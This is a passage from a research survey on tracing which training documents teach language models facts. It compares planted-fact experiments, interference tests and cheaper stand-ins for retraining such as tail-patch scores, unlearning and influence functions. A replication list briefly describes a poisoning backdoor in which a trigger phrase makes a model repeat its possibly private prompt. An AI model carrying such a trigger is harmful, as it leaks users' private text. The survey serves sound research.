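On text that neither model had seen, the average prediction error was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without them. On 10,000 benchmark questions kept out of training, accuracy was 55.15% with them and 55.51% without. The 0.36-point gap is within the sampling error for that many questions, so the experiments did little or no general harm. This may matter most to developers who might add such experiments to runs they would pay for anyway. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that fear of disrupting training is a main reason so few open models contain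 any.

### The experiment on invented facts

The knowledge-acquisition experiment is the closest to the fact planting described in earlier sections. It used four texts about invented subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano wrote 10,000 paraphrases of each. Each text had four questions that a model could hardly answer without training on it.

Instead of fixing the number of copies in advance, Bordt and Pawelczyk had a program adjust it. Every 1,000 steps, the program measured the probability that the model gave to the right answers. If this was below a target that rose steadily through training, the program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch, and if it was above the target, the program halved it. (They later limited the size of each change, because the doubling caused sudden spikes.)

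The final probability was 0.05, short of the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of factual questions correctly. The program had used 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per text. They roughly estimate that the model needs 0.003% of the training data to acquire the knowledge in one text robustly, though "robustly" seems too strong for 25% accuracy. They add that the paraphrases may be less informative than natural text.

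This design teaches facts efficiently, but it is a poor way to measure a document's effect because the number of copies depended on the model's performance so far, whereas Hubble assigned doses at random. When a fact was hard to learn, the program planted more copies of all four texts, which could make a high dose look ineffective.

Feedback can also hide interference. If another experiment in the same run helped the model answer these questions, the program would plant fewer paraphrases, and the final probability might hardly change. A fixed random dose is therefore safer for attribution.

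### Testing for interference

Two experiments are independent, in the definition that Bordt and Pawelczyk use, if adding one to a run doesn't change the distribution of the other's outcome. For experiment $i$ and any set $T$ of other experiments,

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

where $Y_i$ is the outcome and the superscript lists the experiments in the run. Checking this directly for ten experiments would take a run for each of the 1,024 possible combinations, or about 2.9 million GPU-hours at the speed they achieved.

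Their substitute, continual pretraining dependence testing, uses short runs. They trained an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint further with about 1% of the text replaced by data from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and did one more run with the data from all of them. If training on poisoned text changed the scores for invented facts, for example, those two experiments would be dependent.

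To show that the test can detect dependence, they first tried it on benchmarks known to be similar. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They then tested their own experiments and found that none had a statistically significant effect on another's outcome. The method wasn't suitable for the verbatim-memorization experiment, so they left that one unchecked.

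Texts about invented subjects made up 1% of these short runs, about 80 times their 0.012% share of the full run, which should make interference easier to see. But the test can miss effects that build up slowly over 100,000 steps, and a nonsignificant result only rules out effects large enough for the test to detect.

Wei and colleagues made a slower but more direct check. They trained three extra 1B models from scratch, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the private information and one with only the test questions. On its own kind of text, each behaved like the model trained with all three. This check took about 3,400 GPU-hours and covers all of training, but it doesn't measure interference between texts of the same kind.

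The main risk in planting a thousand birthplaces is interference between similar texts. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour. Experiments that plant facts about different composers are very similar, and documents about some composers may teach the model how to answer questions about the rest, as in Jang and colleagues' experiment with list prompts. Evidence that poisoning and maths problems don't interfere doesn't show that Maren Oskild's birthplace is independent of the 999 others. The short test could be adapted by training a checkpoint on half the composers and measuring recall for the other half.

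### Did the earlier results hold up?

Five of the ten experiments repeated published work, and Bordt and Pawelczyk report that all five reproduced the original findings:

- **Contamination.** Test questions that appeared four times with their answers raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and questions that appeared 144 times raised it by 19. Much of the effect of early copies faded with further training.
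- **Unusual strings.** The model memorised dialogues more detectably when they ended in a rare token than when they ended in a random one.
- **Poisoning.** A trigger phrase made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain private text. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like an unpoisoned one.
- **Forgetting.** The model predicted a batch much better just after training on it, then lost a large part of that improvement.
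- **Verbatim completion.** The model completed passages word for word although it had never read those exact passages.

The last one is a removal experiment. Bordt and Pawelczyk found 1,000 passages that the ordinary OLMo 2 1B could complete exactly when given the first 25 tokens. They replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy of one of these passages, then trained the new model, which still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the passages were software licences and website boilerplate, which presumably remain in the corpus in slightly different versions. Removing exact copies therefore left most of the behaviour in place, much as deleting the labelled sentences did for mT5.

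(Some of the missing 25.6% may be due to chance. The passages were ones that the ordinary model could complete at step 90,000, and it completed fewer of them at other points in its own training. The 50 mT5 facts had the same problem.)

These replications are good evidence that a shared run preserves the direction of an effect, but weaker evidence that it preserves the size. The original experiments used other models, and in one case fine-tuning instead of pretraining, so nobody could expect the numbers to match. If interference had changed an effect by a fifth, the replication would probably still have counted as a success.

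However, the method takes much less compute than separate runs. Ten experiments in one run of 2,880 GPU-hours average 288 GPU-hours each, while running them separately would have taken 28,800 in total.

### What a single run leaves out

A shared run can't both include and omit the documents for the same fact. If a random half of the facts on a list are planted, the difference in recall between the two halves estimates the average effect of planting. But it doesn't show what the model would have answered about Oskild without her documents. Finding that out takes a second run, unless the answer is impossible to guess.

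A single run also can't measure variation between seeds, because all the facts and experiments in it share one seed. Comparing OLMo-2-1B-Exp with its twin doesn't solve this problem. Their training losses rose and fell together even after 70% of training, but this is partly because both models were reading the same batches, some of which are harder to predict than others. Speck and Shepard also found that runs with an identical start can still drift.

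With a fixed budget, training a small model many times usually seems better than training a large one once. Sixteen runs of the 1B model use less than half as much compute as one run of the 8B model on 500 billion tokens, and the repetition makes it possible to distinguish an effect from chance. A single pair of large models, trained with and without the planted documents, can then show whether the effect is still visible at that size. For a frontier model, the realistic option is to plant facts at random doses in a run the developer already planned, which allows only comparisons between facts.

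The table applies the formula to the main designs, at the assumed H100 speed and with full-length runs throughout.

| Design | Runs | What it identifies | GPU-hours, 1B on 100B tokens | GPU-hours, 8B on 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many facts at random doses, one seed | 1 | Average effect of the number of copies, with no measure of seed variation | 420 | 17,000 |
| Crossover, one seed | 2 | Recall of each fact with and without its documents, in one pair of models | 830 | 33,000 |
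| Crossover, eight seeds | 16 | Average effect of planting, and how much it varies by chance | 6,700 | 270,000 |
| Natural facts: full data, sources removed, and random text removed, eight seeds each | 24 | Joint effect of the removed sources, apart from the effect of having less text | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| Datamodel on 1,000 random subsets | 1,000 | Average contribution of each document or group | 420,000 | 17 million |
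| 1,000 facts removed one at a time, eight seeds | 8,008 | Effect of removing each fact's documents with all the others in place | 3.3 million | 130 million |

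## Can a cheaper test stand in for retraining?

Few research groups can afford to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model many times, so most researchers tracing facts in a model of that size use a cheaper test. Before relying on such a test, they need to know what it compares and how closely its results match those of retraining. Checking the match requires retraining, so researchers have mostly checked these tests on small models. They have seldom measured fact recall in these checks.

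### One more training step

Chang and colleagues consider retraining intractable for full-scale pretraining, and use a test they call tail-patch. They train the finished model for a single step on one document, keeping all its pretraining settings, and measure how much the probability of the right answer changes. A method's tail-patch score is the average change over the ten documents it ranks highest for each fact.

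Chang and colleagues designed the test to evaluate TrackStar, their own attribution method. Like other gradient-based methods, TrackStar compares the gradient of a document with the gradient of the query and its answer. Before comparing them, it divides each component by its typical size and gives less weight to directions that all the queries share, such as those that reflect the template's wording. It also scales every gradient to the same length so that long documents don't dominate. The researchers applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on C4, which has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Even compressed, the gradients of those passages took up 87 terabytes.

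The table shows results for 5,415 facts. The methods searched the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in T-REx in one test and all of C4 in the other. Gecko is a Google model that compares texts by meaning. The tail-patch scores are changes in probability, presumably in percentage points.

| Documents chosen by | MRR, T-REx | Tail-patch, T-REx | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
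| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| T-REx's own labels | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was much better at finding text that states the fact, but TrackStar's documents raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as BM25's did. They also raised it more than the sentences that T-REx labels as stating the fact. This is broadly consistent with the remove-and-retrain experiments on mT5, in which removing the documents found by the best gradient-based methods had a larger effect than removing the labelled ones.

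However, the tail-patch test favours gradient-based methods by design. If one training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta P\,\nabla L(z)$, where $P$ stands for the optimizer's rescaling of the gradient, then the log-probability of the answer changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(q) \approx \eta\, \nabla L(q)^{\top} P\, \nabla L(z)$$

The right-hand side is a product of two corrected gradients, which is nearly what TrackStar computes. So a high score mostly confirms that TrackStar can predict the effect of one further step. (It isn't automatic, though. The plain product of gradients, without the scaling to equal length, scored only +0.04% on C4.)

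Some of TrackStar's top-ranked documents also suggest that a rise in probability can have little to do with knowing the fact. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the 8B model wrongly answered English. One of the top documents for that answer was a web page that repeats "this entry is only available in English" over and over. Training on that page would probably make "English" a more likely answer to many questions about languages. Across all the facts, 62% of TrackStar's top documents contained at least part of the answer's name.

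### Adding a document isn't the reverse of removing it

The tail-patch test measures what a document adds to a model that has already finished training. The removal effect depends on what the model would have learned without the document. Four invented documents about Maren Oskild show how far apart the two can be:

| Document | Tail-patch score | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| The only page that states her birthplace, which the model already recalls with a probability of 0.99 | At most 0.01 | Large |
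| One of forty copies of an encyclopedia entry, when recall is still 0.60 | Positive | Close to zero |
| A brochure that repeats "Tarvik" fifty times | Positive | Probably close to zero |
| A new biography that was never in the training data | Positive | None, as there is nothing to remove |

The first case may be common. Chang and colleagues found that when a fact was very frequent in C4, TrackStar's top documents were less likely to state it. They suggest that the model learns such facts early, so their gradients are small by the end of training.

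The last case affects how we should read the T-REx results. The 8B model was trained on C4, which is separate from the T-REx sentences but may contain copies of some of them. The +0.52% for labelled sentences is therefore largely the effect of showing a model new text. Only the C4 scores are for documents the model certainly trained on.

The tail-patch step also comes at the very end of training, and Hubble's models memorized texts best when all the copies came late. A document that the model trained on only once, early on, may therefore have a high tail-patch score even though its original effect has faded.

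### A small check against full retraining

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, compared tail-patch scores with the results of retraining. Their own attribution method, DABGO, starts from a sentence the model generated. It trains one copy of the model for ten steps to make the sentence more likely, and another for ten steps to make it less likely. It then ranks the training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies as the most influential. The method can work because the product of two gradients is the same in either order, so a document's effect on a sentence should resemble the sentence's effect on the document, at least for small changes.

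They trained two GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of old books from Project Gutenberg. Their version of the tail-patch test takes one step on the top $k$ texts together, and measures the size of the change in the sentence's probability relative to where it started, whether the change is up or down. With ten texts, the scores were:

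| Texts chosen by | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Random choice | 8.8% | 50.0% |

On Wikipedia, TrackStar did no better than chance and BM25 did far better, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found. Among other differences, Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's correction for wording that queries share, tested whole generated sentences instead of short answers, and used much smaller models. Small models may copy sentences nearly word for word from their training text, which would help BM25. Whatever the reason, a method's rank on the tail-patch test evidently depends a lot on the experimental setup.

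For the retraining check, they took four sentences generated by the Gutenberg models, removed the top 20, 50 or 100 texts each method chose, and retrained from scratch. The loss on the sentences was consistently highest after removing DABGO's choices. They conclude that the tail-patch score is a meaningful way to evaluate attribution methods.

That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. The experiment used only four sentences, which all tested literary style rather than fact recall. Berdoz and colleagues give no correlation between the scores and the retraining results. They also describe no control run, so we can't tell how much of the rise in loss would have happened anyway. The books were cut into blocks of 256 tokens that start every 128 tokens, so nearly every passage is in two blocks. Removing one block leaves each half of its text in a neighbouring block, unless those blocks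 were removed too.

For a proper check, an experimenter could plant 200 facts with different numbers of copies, compute a tail-patch score for each fact's documents, and see how well the scores predict the removal effects from a crossover. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this would take little more compute than the crossover itself.

### Before and after in one run

Instead of taking an extra step at the end, one can measure recall just before and just after the model reads a planted document during ordinary training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, did this with OLMo, an open model. (They are a different group from the one that developed TrackStar.)

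The researchers had GPT-4 write passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They took versions of OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed pretraining on the original data. To add the passages, they replaced part of a batch. In one condition, they trained the model on the same text ten times, once every 100 steps. In another they used ten paraphrases on the same schedule, and in a third they used the text once. Ordinary training then continued, up to step 2,000 for the 7B model saved at 500 billion tokens.

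Each passage had fifteen test prompts. Five repeated one of its sentences, five reworded one, and five required combining several. The measure was the log-probability of the missing phrase, recorded at every step.

It rose immediately after each reading, peaked some steps later, and then fell until the next reading. The peak comes late because the optimizer spreads the effect of each batch over several steps. Gains were largest on the repeated sentences and smallest on the prompts that required combining information. Identical copies produced bigger gains than paraphrases, but the gains from copies faded faster, so the two conditions ended at a similar level. The 7B model gained more from each reading than the 1B model, but later pretraining checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones.

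To describe the fading, Chang, Park and colleagues define retainability $R$ as the share of the peak gain that is still there $t$ steps after the last peak. Between two times $t_1$ and $t_2$, it changes by approximately

$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

For the 7B model saved at 500 billion tokens, $a$ was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with paraphrases, on prompts that repeated a sentence. If the logarithm is base 10, an $a$ of 0.25 means the model loses a quarter of the peak gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Base 10 best fits the gains that remained at the end of the run.

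If the line continues downwards, the gain eventually reaches zero. Chang, Park and colleagues therefore suggest that a model can't learn a fact whose mentions are too far apart, however long it trains. This is an extrapolation, but it would explain why models know so few rare facts.

This design compares the model after it trains on a passage with the same model just before. That works well for measuring the initial jump, since little else can change in a few steps. Over a thousand steps, other text also changes the model, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from the passage's. The passages also seem to have been added at the same time, so a general improvement on prompts of this style would look like learning from each passage. Holding back a random set of passages, as Hubble did, would address both problems.

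Speck and Shepard's experiment is the closest check against a run without the document. In it, the early effect of a single passage was no longer detectable by the end of training. So a jump in recall shows that the model learned something from the document at the time, but not that the finished model's answer depends on the document.

### Unlearning the document

Another approach is to try to make a finished model forget a suspect dataset. Isonuma and Titov's method, UnTrac, does this by adjusting the weights to raise the model's loss on that dataset. If some other text then becomes less probable, the dataset presumably helped the model predict it. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test text instead and measures which training datasets the model now predicts worse. It needs only one round of unlearning, however many datasets there are.

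They checked both against retraining, using a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, an open model from Meta. They pretrained it on eight collections of text, such as Wikipedia, news and books, then retrained it without each collection in turn and measured the effect on the probability of toxic language, gender-biased sentences and false answers to questions. The table gives the correlation between estimated and real effects.

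| Method | Toxic | Biased | False | Toxic, unequal sizes | Biased, unequal sizes | False, unequal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Influence functions (best version on average) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |

Unlearning was the only approach with a positive correlation in every column. But a correlation over eight collections is very imprecise, and Isonuma and Titov acknowledge that it can't reach statistical significance. They averaged over subsets of the test data to make it more reliable, but this doesn't add collections. They also chose the settings for unlearning using the toxic-language test, so the results in that column may overstate how well unlearning works. The optimizer makes a large difference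 too. UnTrac scored 0.42 on toxic language with Adam, a standard optimizer, and −0.15 with plain gradient steps.

These tests involve whole collections of text, and their averages wouldn't reveal a problem with unlearning a single document. If an experimenter unlearns one of the forty copies of Oskild's encyclopedia entry, "Tarvik" becomes less probable wherever Oskild's name appears, because the model doesn't store the copies separately. Unlearning one of several redundant documents is therefore closer to removing them all than to removing just that one.

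Unlearning may also suppress knowledge without removing it. Matlin and colleagues cite research, by Deeb and Roger among others, in which models recovered some of the suppressed knowledge after training on other, independent facts. A model that never had any source for Oskild's birthplace could not recover it this way. According to other work they cite, unlearning can also damage knowledge of neighbouring topics. Matlin and colleagues therefore recommend using unlearning only to screen candidates, and testing the ones that look important by retraining or further pretraining.

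### What do influence functions approximate?

Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of removing a document without any further training. Their estimates agree well with retraining for simple models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point that training can reach. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* explains why neural networks don't meet either condition.

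*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) compared influence functions with leave-one-out retraining of neural networks and found that the two often matched poorly. Influence functions were a much better match for what the paper calls the proximal Bregman response function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes this as starting from the trained model and changing its weights to raise or lower the loss on one document, with penalties for moving the weights far and for changing the model's predictions.

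So influence functions approximate a small adjustment to a finished model, which makes them closer to careful unlearning than to retraining. The adjustment can't account for how training might have gone differently without the document, or for how the model might have learned the same fact from other documents.

EK-FAC may still rank documents well. In the retraining experiments on mT5, removing the documents chosen by the best version of EK-FAC made the model miss about half of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Results in pretraining are less encouraging. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) that used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in Pythia-160M, trained on 1 billion tokens of web text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% and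 made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Scoring individual tokens and correcting for these patterns worked much better. A fact usually takes up only a few tokens of a document, so the same problem may well affect fact tracing.

### Differentiating through the whole of training

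*MAGIC* avoids the approximation by calculating how the output would respond to each document's weight over the entire training run. Let $w_i$ be the weight of document $i$, normally 1, and $f(w)$ the finished model's output on the query. The derivative of $f$ with respect to all the weights, taken through every training step, is the metagradient. The prediction for a model trained on a subset $S$ is then

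$$f(S) \approx f(D) - \sum_{i \notin S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

A single metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that such predictions have nearly perfectly matched the effects of removing data.

That is the best agreement claimed for any of these substitutes, but each prediction applies to one specific model, so estimating the removal effect takes a separate calculation for each of several seeds.

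Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight has a small and predictable effect on the result. Ordinary training often isn't smooth enough. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes changing the training procedure to make it smoother, and applies metagradients to models with up to 2 billion parameters. Someone tracing a fact in an existing model can't change how it was trained.

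The compute needed depends on the number of queries. *MAGIC* needs a forward and a backward pass through all of training for each one. This is efficient for a single fact, because it gives an estimate for every document in the corpus. But 1,000 planted facts would take 1,000 such pairs of passes, while a crossover with eight seeds takes 16 training runs in total. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* therefore aims to recover the metagradients of many queries together.

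Finally, the formula is linear, so it fails on redundant documents, as the earlier linear methods did. The derivative for each of the three paraphrases of Oskild's birthplace is about zero, so the formula predicts that removing all three would have no effect. It can make this error even when its predictions for random subsets are accurate.

### Getting the optimizer right

Other methods also follow the course of training but use rougher approximations. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, identify one large source of error. Existing formulas assume that each update subtracts a multiple of the gradient. But developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses both to set the size of each update. Leaving out one document changes those averages, which affects all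 later updates.

Their corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks these effects. They tested it by leaving an example out of a single update, finishing the training run, and comparing the actual change in loss with the method's estimate. The table shows rank correlations over 50 examples for each language model.

| Model and training text | Learning rate | Old formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
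| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction improves the correlation in every row and roughly doubles it in several. But the estimates get worse as the learning rate rises. In further tests with small image classifiers, they also got worse the more training steps followed the example. The ranking was nearly perfect for examples close to the end of training.

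In pretraining, the estimates are likely to be much less accurate for documents that appear early in training, because pretraining takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. The GPT-2 runs took at most 96 steps, with three passes over up to 1,024 blocks of text in batches of 32. The Llama runs took 64.

Deng and colleagues also tested the method against an easier standard than removing an example entirely. In the GPT-2 runs, the model trained on each example three times, so when they left an example out of one update, the model still trained on it twice. They measured the effect on general text and summaries, so how well the method predicts fact recall remains unknown.

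### A test with no training at all

Tiwari and colleagues propose a test for text that a model may have memorised, which needs only the finished model. It divides the probability of a text's ending after its own opening by the average probability of that ending after random openings. If the model gives "Tarvik" a probability of 0.50 after "Maren Oskild was born in" and an average of 0.0005 after random openings, the ratio is 1,000. A common name such as "United States of America" would have a lower ratio, because the model often produces it after other openings too.

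On the 50 Wikipedia passages for which GPT-2 had been retrained, the logarithm of this ratio correlated at 0.71 with the effect of leaving out the passage. It therefore accounts for about half of the variation in that effect, which is impressive for a test that requires no training.

However, the ratio measures how closely the model connects an ending with an opening, and can't show which document the connection came from. It may be a useful first check on whether an answer is specific to the question or just a common guess.

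### Small models as proxies

Another option is to retrain a smaller model. By the earlier estimates, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about a fortieth of the compute needed to train one with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. To show which documents matter most, the small model's removal effects only need to rank the documents in the same order as the large model's, even if the effects differ in size.

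There is some evidence that small models can stand in for larger ones. Matlin and colleagues report that in the experiment by Coalson and colleagues, the tokens chosen using a 160-million-parameter model also reduced toxicity in models of up to 1 billion parameters. But all the models trained on the same corpus, and the outcome was toxicity, which depends on many documents. Matlin and colleagues also cite research on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters in which proxy models' rankings disagreed with more direct measures of how useful the text was.

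For facts, the direct evidence is about the number of copies. In Hubble, more copies of a biography led to better recall in both the 1B and the 8B models. That result is reassuring but unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether an encyclopedia entry, a memoir and a concert review would rank in the same order in both models.

Chang and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt it. As their models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, the documents that TrackStar ranked highest increasingly stated the fact outright. They suggest that more capable models rely more on such documents. If so, a small proxy would give too much credit to texts that merely make an answer such as "Tarvik" more likely in general. (TrackStar may also simply work better on larger models, and only retraining at both sizes could settle which explanation is right.)

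Small models also recall fewer facts. If a 154-million-parameter model never learns Oskild's birthplace, removing any of the documents about her has no effect on its recall, so the proxy can't rank them. Planting more copies would solve this, but it would make the documents more redundant than they are in the large model's training data.

Despite these problems, retraining a small model with and without planted documents seems better than the other substitutes for most questions about how models learn facts, because it measures the actual effect of removing documents from training. The other substitutes are more useful when the question is about one particular large model, or when there are too many candidate documents to test by retraining.

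| Substitute | Comparison it makes | Evidence that it agrees with retraining | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-patch test | Finished model before and after one more step on the document | Four generated sentences from small models of literary text, with no correlation reported | Misses facts the model already knows well; rewards text that repeats the answer |
| Before and after a planted document | Same model just before and just after reading it | Runs with and without a passage show an early effect too, but not a lasting one | Gains fade, and other text changes the model in the meantime |
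| Unlearning | Finished model before and after reversed training on the text | Correlations of 0.25 to 0.81 over eight text collections, 125M model | Exaggerates the effect of redundant documents; forgotten facts can return |
| Influence functions | Small adjustment to the finished model | Often poor for leaving out one example; better for choosing groups of documents in the mT5 tests | Ignore the different path training might have taken |
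| *MAGIC* | Slope of the output as the document's weight changes, over all of training | Reportedly near-perfect for one specific model | Needs smooth training and a full pass per query; misses fully redundant sources |
| AdamW-influence | Leaving the document out of one update | Correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.28 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, in runs of under 100 steps | Less accurate with high learning rates and long training |
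| Probability ratio | Ending after its own opening and after random openings | Correlation of 0.71 over 50 passages, GPT-2 | Can't tell which document taught the answer |
| Small proxy model | Real retraining at a smaller size | Token choices for reducing toxicity carried over from 160M to 1B; more copies helped recall at both 1B and 8B | May rank documents differently, and knows too few rare facts |
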